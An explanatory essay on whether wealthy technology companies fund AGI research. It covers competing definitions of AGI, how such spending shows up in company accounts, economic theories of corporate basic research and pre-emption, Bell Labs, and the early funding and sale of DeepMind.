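# Whether Wealthy Technology Companies Fund Artificial General Intelligence Research or Other Ventures

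## What counts as funding AGI research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Through the 2000s, few researchers worked on it openly, and their projects struggled to raise a few million dollars. Several of the world's richest companies now say their goal is AGI or something beyond it. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta run very large data centres, so they are called hyperscalers. Together, the four will spend over $700 billion in 2026 on lasting assets, mostly computing power for AI ("compute").

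These companies could afford long-term bets well before they made this one. Meta's advertising business alone brings in more than $40 billion a quarter, which Fortune (2025) noted is enough to pay for AI that isn't immediately profitable. None of the four companies reports AGI research separately in its accounts. They publish totals for research and development and for buildings and equipment, so working out whether that money funds AGI research or something else requires deciding what AGI is and which spending brings it nearer.

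### What the companies mean by AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that could rival the human brain and do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a non-profit that tests AI models, reproduces the passage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term stayed in technical papers for years, and its meaning has drifted since it spread beyond them.

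*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts current definitions of AGI into three groups, based on how well a system learns new things, how closely it matches human cognition, or the economic value of what it can do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses an economic definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND's researchers checked.

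Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, defines AGI by comparing machines with people, but its researchers have used different comparison groups. Its 2023 scale, as summarized in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), defines "Competent" AGI as performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A system could beat the median person and still fall short of the median skilled adult. Burnell and colleagues, at the same lab, propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, against a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Anthropic's safety policy, according to Sarma and colleagues, includes a narrower threshold: AI that can carry out AI research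 and development by itself.

Since 2025 the companies have talked less about AGI and more about superintelligence, and they disagree more about what that word means. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would do so in virtually every domain. This rules out AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, however good it is at that. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a "humanist superintelligence" that is close to the opposite, because it tends to be specific to one domain. His main example is medical diagnosis, where he reports that Microsoft's system solved 85% of a medical journal's case challenges and human doctors solved at best about 20%. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*,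 a letter that Mark Zuckerberg signed in July 2025, promises everyone an AI that helps them reach their own goals, but gives no test for whether Meta has built it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the choice between "AGI" and "superintelligence" as largely a matter of product road maps, which seems right for at least Microsoft and Meta.

Small changes in wording can move expectations by decades. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey in which the median estimate gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. The same survey's estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116. A company deciding how long to wait for a return would plan very differently around those two dates.

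*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that the definitions also differ in their commercial consequences. The clearest case is the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, under a clause whose history Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Charter's definition was too vague to determine when that had happened, so in 2023 the two companies agreed that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they dropped the clause, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"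 (OpenAI, 2026).

Just over four months later, in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra and welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes from the exchange that AGI has become a marketing term. By the end of November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

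Some critics think the vagueness helps attract funding. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that investors can keep believing in a promise with no clear definition and no date, because nobody can show that it has failed. A technology with a narrow purpose, such as a new kind of insulin, recovers less easily from disappointment. The argument is plausible, but it rests on public statements by AGI's promoters and does not show that investors would have given less to a better-defined goal. The Microsoft contract also suggests that vagueness has drawbacks, since both sides wanted a firmer definition once large sums depended on the term.

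The aim of the work matters more than the exact threshold for AGI when classifying past spending. Research on general ability counts as AGI research even if the company did not call it that at the time, while a diagnostic system for hospitals does not count even if its maker calls it superintelligence.

### Four kinds of spending

Companies spend money on AI in at least four ways, and announcements tend to run them together.

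Long-horizon research is work that takes many years to produce useful results, if it produces any. For example, a team might test a new way for machines to learn from experience, with no product depending on the result. Training the next model is closer to engineering, because a lab adds compute, data and refinements to a method that already works and expects a better model within months. AI products are the assistants, search features and advertising tools that people use, and answering each request takes some compute. Hyperscalers also build data centres to rent out, where customers decide what to run.

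OpenAI once distinguished between research and products. In 2019, in a passage that Willison quotes, it said the obvious way to cover its computing costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It chose to license its technology to Microsoft instead. Since it released ChatGPT three years later, its research has been hard to separate from its products.

Suppose, for example, that a company spends $10 billion on a data centre full of AI chips and divides the chips' computing time over their life as follows.

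| Use | Share of computing time | Share of the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Renting to outside customers | 50% | $5 billion |
| Running the company's own AI products | 25% | $2.5 billion |
| Training the next model | 20% | $2 billion |
| Long-horizon research | 5% | $0.5 billion |

All four uses need the building, so the company can describe the whole $10 billion as spending on any one of them without saying anything strictly false. The cloud division can present it to clients as new capacity, the product team can say it keeps the chatbot running, and the engineers can call it the machine that will train the next model. The founder can tell shareholders it is an investment in superintelligence. The split can also change, since the same chips can train a model in March and run the chatbot for customers in April.

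A strict reader would count $0.5 billion of this as AGI research. Someone who expects larger models to keep gaining general ability would add the training, for a total of $2.5 billion. The rented half is harder to classify because the customer may be a frontier lab (an organisation that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic). In that case, some of the $5 billion also supports AGI research, but the lab pays for it through its rent. Adding the hyperscaler's construction bill to the lab's research budget would therefore count that money twice.

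Most of the disagreement is over whether training the next model counts as AGI research. Microsoft and OpenAI faced a version of this problem in their contract. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, measured by the computing involved. In effect, a large enough training run was prohibited whatever product it was for. This is only weak evidence of what the two companies believed about AGI, since they may have chosen a size cap because it is easier to check than a ban on a kind of research.

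### How the spending appears in company accounts

Company accounts do not sort money by its ultimate purpose, so none of the four kinds has its own line. Reading the accounts requires four accounting terms, which the example of a very small software firm can explain. Suppose the firm's operations bring in $150 of cash this year, after wages and bills.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. If a firm buys a $100 server that will last five years, it pays the $100 at once, but its profit falls by only $20 a year. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

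R&D expense is the research and development cost that a company reports for the year. It includes the full wages of programmers who improve the company's software and of researchers who work on a theory of intelligence, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart. At large technology companies, most R&D expense is for products.

Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus capex. For this firm it is $150 minus $100, or $50.

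In a share buyback, a company buys its own shares, which is one way to return money to shareholders. For example, a firm with 100 shares could spend $40 of its free cash flow to buy two of them at $20 each. The owners of the other 98 would then hold a slightly larger part of the company, and the $40 would no longer be available for research or anything else.

Capex and R&D expense overlap, so adding them overstates total spending. When researchers use a server, its depreciation normally becomes part of R&D expense. If we assume for simplicity that the whole $10 billion data centre in the earlier example wears out over five years, its depreciation reduces the company's profit by $2 billion a year. Long-horizon research, with 5% of the computing time, accounts for $100 million of that, and model training for another $400 million. Both amounts would normally be included in R&D expense, which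 also covers the wages of people who work on products such as spreadsheets and photo filters.

### Five routes to AGI research

Money from technology companies and their founders reaches AGI research by five routes:

- an in-house lab, such as the superintelligence team that Microsoft formed under Suleyman in November 2025;
- an acquisition, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014;
- an equity stake, or part-ownership, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI, which goes back to an investment of $1 billion in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026);
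- cloud credits, which are free or discounted computing time, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google gave OpenAI in its non-profit years;
- a founder's private fortune, such as the one behind Elon Musk's early donations to OpenAI.

The funding route affects what an outsider can see. An in-house lab's wages go into R&D expense. The price of an acquisition or a stake normally isn't counted in R&D expense, capex or free cash flow, so a company can invest a very large sum in AGI without changing any of these figures. Cloud credits are hard to value because the provider counts them at its own prices, which are higher than its computing costs. A founder's donations do not appear in the company's accounts.

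### The question

The historical part of the question is whether these companies and their founders funded AGI research, and why they started when they did if many of them had the money years earlier. They still count as funding it if they hoped for useful products along the way, since hardly any company would pay for research without that hope.

Spending on a laboratory should also be compared with other uses of the money. Almost any laboratory looks like a long-term investment compared with share buybacks, but the same laboratory can look like a small expense compared with a company's own products, its rented data centres, or ventures such as self-driving cars and rockets.

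Researchers disagree about how to reach AGI, and a company that pays for ever larger language models is funding one of the proposed approaches. It may be spending billions on AGI research while other approaches get almost nothing.

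## Why would a company pay for research that may take decades?

A share buyback returns money to shareholders at once, while a long research project takes years to pay off and may return nothing. Companies compare the two by discounting, which means calculating what future money is worth today, given what they could earn elsewhere in the meantime. The 2023 survey's median dates were 2047 for machines outperforming humans and 2116 for full automation. If a company wants a return of 10% a year, $1 billion arriving in 2047 was worth about $100 million in 2023, and $1 billion arriving in 2116 was worth about $141,000. A company's guess about when AGI will arrive can therefore be enough to decide whether it funds the research.

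However, a company can fund research for decades and be right that it would succeed, yet other companies may still make most of the profit.

### Why companies underinvest in basic research

Appropriability is how much of the profit from its discoveries a company can keep. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies capture too little of the value of basic research to pay for enough of it. Kenneth Arrow analyzed the reasons in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

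Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. If they do pay, they can reproduce it at almost no cost and resell it. Secrecy helps only up to a point, because products reveal some of the research behind them and employees take what they know to their next job.

Patents solve part of this. Arrow gives the example of a company that runs elaborate tests and finds that a certain metal resists high heat. In principle, a patent could make everyone who uses the metal for that purpose pay. But another inventor might use the result as a reason to test chemically related metals, and no workable patent system would make him pay for that. Basic research mostly produces results that other researchers build on in this way. Arrow therefore expected companies to underinvest in research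 generally, and in basic research most of all.

Large companies are also better able to bear the risk that research will fail. Nobody will insure against failed research, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. But a corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can absorb the losses itself. A laboratory that costs $1 billion a year would use less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. However, a company's wealth does not stop rivals from using the results of its research.

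Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, would have to finance much of the research. He also thought that a new field should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence came in. That requires researchers to share results freely between projects, which competing companies have good reason to prevent.

Nearly half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still agreed with most of his early work, but he no longer assumed that scientists do basic research with little interest in practical uses. His study of the transistor had changed his mind, and he now counted computer science among the fields where researchers look for deep understanding while trying to solve practical problems. If he is right, a company that pays for basic research in AI has a better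 chance of using the results than Arrow's argument suggests.

Nelson also thought that he and Arrow had been too ready to describe uncertainty with probabilities. In many of the cases he studied, the people involved had not imagined the path that research eventually took. The probabilities later in this section only illustrate how a decision works, and no company could have looked up the real ones.

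### Why some companies pay anyway

Nelson had already noted an exception in his 1959 paper. Basic research often produces something other than what its sponsor wanted, and a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for it than a company that sells only one product, which will usually have to leave it unused.

Small improvements are also worth more to larger companies. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the gain from a better production process grows with the amount of output it applies to. Suppose machine learning research makes a company's advertising 1% more effective, and revenue rises by the same proportion. A company with $160 billion in annual advertising revenue would gain $1.6 billion a year, while one with $16 million would gain $160,000, which might not pay for a single researcher. A very large company can therefore support a laboratory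 with the revenue from small improvements while it waits for more ambitious results.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg asked this question in his 1990 essay *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, reprinted as Rosenberg (2009). Part of his answer was that a company can profit from being first, even if it can't keep others out forever. By the time rivals have copied a discovery, the company that made it may have customers, experience and a better version.

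Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a different reason in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). Absorptive capacity is a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, learn it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, and that its own research is one of the main sources of that knowledge. The biotechnology company Amgen illustrates this. Eugene Goldwasser, a university professor, had purified small amounts of erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Amgen's scientists used his samples to find the gene, worked out how to manufacture the protein and secured the patents ahead of their rivals. A company without its own scientists could hardly have done much with the samples.

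In the Fuqua School of Business's *Why Companies Should Prioritize Science*, Duke University economist Ashish Arora says it is hard for a company to earn unusual profits from university science because all its competitors can use it too. He and his colleague Sharon Belenzon argue that companies that do research themselves can get to the useful findings first.

Añón Higón, in *Corporate Basic Research and First-movers*, tested Rosenberg's claim that basic research gives companies a first-mover advantage, using data on Spanish manufacturers from 2006 to 2011. Companies that consistently did basic research in-house were more likely to introduce products that were new to the market, in both low-tech and high-tech industries. The research made no difference to how likely they were to imitate. This is some evidence for Rosenberg's claim, though new products from Spanish manufacturers are very different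 from research that takes decades.

These reasons justify some kinds of spending better than others. A company that wants to recognise a breakthrough made elsewhere needs good researchers and enough computing power to test new ideas, but it doesn't need to outspend everyone else.

### What a rival does to the calculation

A company has a much stronger reason to spend heavily on research if someone else might invent something first. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and would earn $120 million with a new invention. If a new competitor got the invention instead, the two companies would share the market and earn $40 million each.

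| Who is deciding | Profit with the invention | Profit without it | Value of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, if nobody else can get it | $120 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Monopolist, if the competitor will otherwise get it | $120 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Competitor | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |

The top row shows Arrow's case. He compared a monopolist safe from all competition with an inventor in a competitive industry, and found that the monopolist had less to gain. Most of its $120 million would only replace profit it was already earning, which economists call the replacement effect.

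In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed one assumption by letting a newcomer compete for the invention. The monopolist would now lose $80 million a year if it did nothing, while the newcomer could gain only $40 million, so the monopolist will outbid it. This is pre-emption, or investing in an innovation mainly to stop a rival from getting it first. The result holds whenever two competitors would together earn less than a single monopolist. Here they would earn $80 million instead of $120 million, and the $40 million difference is how much more the monopolist can afford to bid.

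A monopolist may even pay for an invention that would add nothing to its own profit, because keeping the competitor out would still be worth $60 million a year.

In practice, a company is rarely certain that a rival will succeed. The invention's average value to the monopolist here is $20 million plus $60 million times the chance that the competitor will otherwise get it. If the monopolist puts that chance at 10%, the invention is worth $26 million to it, less than the $40 million the competitor would pay. At one in three, both would pay $40 million, and at 90% the monopolist would pay $74 million. With the same wealth and the same invention, the monopolist would pay more because it thinks the competitor is more likely to succeed. Rich companies could therefore ignore a field for years and then spend heavily on it within months, without learning anything new about the technology's value.

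Shapiro (2012) reconciles the two results in *Competition and Innovation* by arguing that companies have more reason to innovate when innovation would win or protect profitable sales. Arrow's monopolist keeps its customers whether or not it innovates, while Gilbert and Newbery's could lose many of them if it doesn't.

### Where AGI may not fit

Gilbert lists the conditions that pre-emption relies on, and AGI research meets few of them. The company that spends the most must be nearly certain to win, and its patent must shut everyone else out of the new technology. There can be no other way into the market, and the monopolist must have no competition in its old business. A newcomer that wins must also be unable to strike a deal with the monopolist.

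A company's incentive also depends on whether the invention would destroy its old business. Suppose that whoever gets AGI earns $120 million a year and everyone else earns nothing. AGI is worth $120 million a year to a newcomer, which has no existing profits to lose. It is worth only $70 million to a monopolist that earns $100 million now and thinks there is an even chance that a rival will get AGI if it doesn't, because the monopolist would expect to earn an average of $50 million without it. Jennifer Reinganum built models in which spending more improves a company's odds without guaranteeing success. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1984), her reply to Gilbert and Newbery, she concluded that the established company will win the patent less than half the time. The answer can change if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports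 that it is easy to construct such examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as fast as its challenger.

Large technology companies differ in how much of their existing income AI could replace. A company that sells advertisements beside search results could lose that income if people ask an AI system instead. One that rents out data centres may gain whichever lab succeeds, because the labs are its customers. The replacement effect should therefore hold back the search company more, but that company could also lose more to a rival.

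A rich company can also let someone else do the research and then buy it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the winner being unable to sell its patent. In the earlier example, a newcomer earns $40 million a year from the invention and the monopolist would gain $80 million from owning it, so a sale at any price in between benefits both. Salant showed that if such sales are possible, newcomers who are better at research always win the race. Waiting and then buying a small lab is therefore a serious alternative to starting one for a large company. It works less well if several large companies bid for the same lab, its founders won't sell, or a regulator blocks the purchase.

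Most importantly, no patent covers AGI, and several labs may reach it by similar methods. Gilbert notes that without exclusive rights, each additional company that can develop a technology independently tends to reduce what the others earn from it. The $120 million prize then disappears, but companies may still feel pressure to spend. If a company would earn $40 million with its own version and only $10 million without one, it should still pay up to $30 million to develop it. Its rivals face the same choice, so they may all spend heavily and end up no better off than before.

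Rich incumbents can threaten one another as much as any newcomer can. Microsoft, for instance, feared losing OpenAI to Amazon.

### Spare cash and pet projects

Everything so far assumes that companies spend money to make more of it. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Michael Jensen (1986) argued that managers of cash-rich companies often have other motives. He thought they would rather keep spare cash than return it to shareholders, because a bigger company gives them more power and usually more pay. Keeping the cash also lets them avoid asking outside investors for money and facing their questions.

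Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do. He meant the cash left over after a company has funded every project that is worth its cost, so spending it inside the company is wasteful by definition.

Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Demand for oil had fallen, so the industry needed to shrink, but its managers kept spending heavily on exploration, where estimates of the return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents on the dollar. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen counts such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

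Technology companies are only partly comparable to the oil companies of the early 1980s, which were spending too much on a shrinking business. Investors could estimate the value of an oil field fairly well, but nobody can value AGI research with similar confidence. This makes it easier for a manager who wants a prestigious laboratory to defend it, whether or not it is a good idea.

Pre-emption can also be an excuse for waste. Jensen's later article, *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (1993), describes what happened after drivers switched to radial tyres, which last three to five times as long as the older kind. The world needed far fewer tyre factories, but each manufacturer feared its rivals and kept investing "so that we will have a chair when the music stops". Much of that investment was wasted. The owner of General Tire even increased its research spending,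 which its chairman described to Congress as a rational, long-term approach.

### Telling a long bet from waste

The most useful evidence is probably what happened just before a company increased its spending. If a rival had made progress and the company's cash had hardly changed, pre-emption is the better explanation. If cash had built up while the technology and the competition stood still, Jensen's explanation is better. When rivals make progress and cash builds up at the same time, as often happens in a boom, timing is little help in choosing between the two explanations.

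Jensen preferred to look at share prices. He cited a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981. Shares in industrial companies tended to rise when they announced more investment, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission found a similar rise for research and development. This suggests that investors don't regard research as wasteful in general. But share prices only reflect what investors think at the time, and investors can be too impatient with a good long-term project or too enthusiastic about a bad one.

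Outside funding is another clue that a company treats its research as an investment, because the company has to persuade investors who are free to refuse. Managers are also treating a project as an investment if they decide in advance what would make them end it, and then end it when that happens. It also helps to know whether anyone in the company uses the results.

An investment's outcome is weaker evidence of the company's judgment than it seems, because a wise bet on a one-in-ten chance will usually fail and a vanity project will occasionally make a fortune. Jensen attributed the oil companies' bad purchases partly to bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry.

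### The decline of corporate science

Large companies have changed their minds about basic research before. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues write that American companies began doing it between the world wars. They argue that companies did this research themselves partly because American universities were still weak in many of the fields the companies needed.

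By the 1980s the trend had reversed. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi followed American listed companies that did research and development from 1980 to 2006, and measured their research by the scientific papers their employees wrote. The number of papers per company fell by about 20% a decade. The stock-market value associated with a company's scientific research also fell, while the value associated with its patents held steady. National Science Foundation figures show that research, as distinct from development, fell from about 30% of American business R&D in 1985 to below 20% in 2015.

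The three economists linked the decline to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. The second link fits Nelson's argument from 1959, since a narrower company has fewer uses for a surprising result. The economists did not find that the decline came from companies doing just as much science but publishing less of it. Science had not become less useful for inventing things either.

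Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested the problem of appropriability more directly in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021). They collected about 800,000 papers by company scientists from 1980 to 2015 and looked at which patents cited them. Companies tended to produce more research when their own patents drew on it, and less when their rivals' patents did. This strongly supports Arrow's basic point, although patent citations don't capture what rivals learn by hiring a company's researchers or use without patenting.

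After retreating from research in many other fields, companies published a growing number of AI papers. An explanation of why they fund AGI research therefore has to include why they made an exception for AI.

### Bell Labs

Admirers of corporate research usually cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Its researchers built the first transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication there the following year. The transistor shows how practical and basic research can advance each other. According to Nelson, William Shockley's team succeeded in building a semiconductor amplifier, but it didn't work the way they had predicted. Shockley concluded that the existing theory was incomplete, worked on a better one and later shared a Nobel Prize.

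AT&T paid for Bell Labs' research from an unusually safe income. It ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and regulators set prices to cover its costs and give it a reasonable return. AT&T's local telephone companies paid a fee that helped fund Bell Labs, and they passed it on to customers through phone bills. If AT&T had cut research, regulators could have lowered its prices, so shareholders would not necessarily have gained much, whereas an ordinary company can keep what it saves on research.

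AT&T's business also suited slow research. Its equipment lasted for decades, and it could use improvements in anything from materials to switching across its national network. Losing control of a discovery hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with strong competitors. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. Bell Labs continued to do basic research for decades afterwards.

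AT&T's monopoly gave it a safe income to pay for research, but that income also gave it a reason not to use some of the results, which is the drawback Arrow described. In *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), the historian Mark Clark recounts how a Bell Labs engineer built a working answering machine in the 1930s. AT&T's managers held the technology back because they feared that people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded.

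The government broke up AT&T in 1984. Jensen called the breakup one of the court system's outstanding successes and credited it with helping to create over $125 billion in value for AT&T and the regional companies that split from it. That figure leaves out whatever the rest of the world lost as the companies' research shrank. After the breakup, Bell Labs belonged to a company with competitors. In 1996 AT&T spun most of it off into Lucent, an equipment maker, whose successor withdrew from basic physics research in 2008.

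Google and Meta later built businesses that also made large, steady profits, but no regulator limited those profits. They could afford a lab like Bell Labs, but unlike AT&T, they could keep any money they chose not to spend on it.

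## How did AGI projects find money before OpenAI?

In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg proposed funding AGI research through a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm and back several promising teams at once. It would drop teams that stopped making progress and take on others with new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety, and once a team made serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

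Legg was responding to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had the impression that the institute thought AGI was too dangerous for anything except a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design. Legg thought relying on one tightly constrained design would almost certainly fail. His plan resembles Arrow's advice for new fields, but it needed someone who could pay for several AGI teams when even one team had trouble finding money.

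### A $25 million budget

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, had been refining the same AGI design since about 1996. Around the turn of the century, his company Webmind had 45 people working on AGI. By October 2010 he had almost finished a 900-page book about the design and had a software framework, OpenCog, to build it in. He then worked out what building it would cost.

Goertzel wanted about ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run efficiently across many computers, five people for robotics and five to build a virtual world. Support staff, a business manager and the project's two leaders brought the total to 33. At $130,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office raised that to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought he could do it for $10 million to $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil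 or China.

The money was supposed to produce an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel thought this would take three to eight years.

Goertzel had already spoken to a fair number of people who could afford to fund his project, and many were interested but not confident enough to pay. He thought a potential funder would ask an AI expert at the local university, who would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, widely considered wildly optimistic, predicted it for 2029, so Goertzel expected investors who believed Kurzweil to start worrying about it in about 2025. None of them would read a 900-page book, and the book couldn't prove that the design would work anyway. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration that would make people take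 AGI seriously, as Sputnik had done for space flight, but he couldn't build one without the money.

Researchers in the field were not especially hopeful about what money could do either. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarizes the answers of 21 people who attended a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median estimate gave AI an even chance of passing for a human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding, they changed their forecasts by only a few years. The sample was tiny and, because of a typo, some were asked about $1 billion instead. Still, a funder who believed them had little reason to hurry. For an investor who wanted a 10% annual return, $1 billion arriving in 2040 was worth only about $52 million in 2009, roughly twice Goertzel's budget, before allowing for any chance of failure.

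The people who turned Goertzel down may well have been right. Nobody has shown that his design can produce human-level AGI. He estimated that his colleagues had built about 40% of it by 2010, mostly the parts that were useful for commercial projects, and he warned that 40% of a brain doesn't do 40% of what a whole brain does. An investor therefore couldn't judge the design from the finished part. The design also left several research problems unsolved, each of which he thought was big enough for a doctoral thesis. Even an investor who expected AGI within a few decades could have refused to fund this design.

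### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis didn't have a demonstration either. He was a former child chess prodigy from London who had designed successful video games, run a studio that failed, and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They planned to build AGI by copying the brain's general learning methods but not its physical wiring.

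The fullest account of what happened next is *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind based partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Mallaby also spoke to rivals and to Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis, but the book's account of private negotiations probably depends a good deal on Hassabis's memory.

DeepMind's founders wanted money from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who had been Facebook's first outside investor. Thiel paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the summit, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. *Book Review*, an essay about Mallaby's book, says the introduction came from Eliezer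 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute whose approach Legg had criticized the year before.

DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article that also draws on the biography, puts his investment at $2.3 million, about the same amount at the exchange rates of the time. Thiel got nearly half of the company in return, which valued DeepMind at roughly $5 million.

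Accounts of Thiel's motives differ. Hodson says Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did, and reports that in 2009 Thiel said his greatest fear was that the technology would arrive too slowly. In Mallaby's account, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he no longer wanted to invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. A believer in AGI would normally welcome signs that it was becoming feasible, so the refusal fits Mallaby's explanation better, although the price alone could have put Thiel off.

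AI had become more mainstream because of a result that year from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. The group trained a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, that was far better than earlier systems at recognising objects in photographs. Hinton and two of his students then set up a company with no products and auctioned it. DeepMind bid $10 million, which Huxiu describes as staking everything it had. Google won with $44 million, or about $15 million for each of the three researchers. The breakthrough made DeepMind's plans more believable, but it also made researchers much harder for it to afford.

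Other wealthy people partly replaced Thiel. He had introduced Hassabis to Elon Musk, who invested $5 million and, according to Huxiu, mainly wanted to make sure that responsible people controlled AI. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million in one round, as much as Goertzel had wanted for five years. Of that, $13.6 million came from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

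### Why Hassabis sold to Google

By then Hassabis was spending about half his time trying to raise money in California, and he hated it. Musk had boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page, which helped bring the company to Google's attention.

When Page was trying to buy Hassabis's company in 2013, he argued that Hassabis could spend much of his career building a company the size of Google, or he could use the resources Google already had and work on AGI instead. Page was interested in the subject himself. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that Page once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

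Hodson disagrees with Mallaby about how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. He writes that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games. Both accounts could be right, since DeepMind may have had enough money for its staff at the time but far too little for its ambitions. It lost £282 million in 2017, more than ten times what it had raised in the 2013 round. A games business would have needed to be extraordinarily successful to cover that.

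Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind and offered more money than Google. Mallaby describes a dinner at which Hassabis tested how much Mark Zuckerberg cared about AI. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, but he seemed just as enthusiastic when Hassabis brought up other technologies, including virtual reality and 3-D printing. Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI was, and turned Facebook down. The test was rough but a reasonable way to find out whether Facebook would still pay for the research if something more fashionable came along. A few months later, Facebook agreed to buy the virtual-reality company Oculus for about $2 billion.

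Musk tried to buy DeepMind as well. Hassabis doubted that he could provide enough money and compute, especially without Thiel's support.

Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, according to Huxiu, but earlier reports gave lower figures. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million when the news broke that January, and Hodson reported $600 million.

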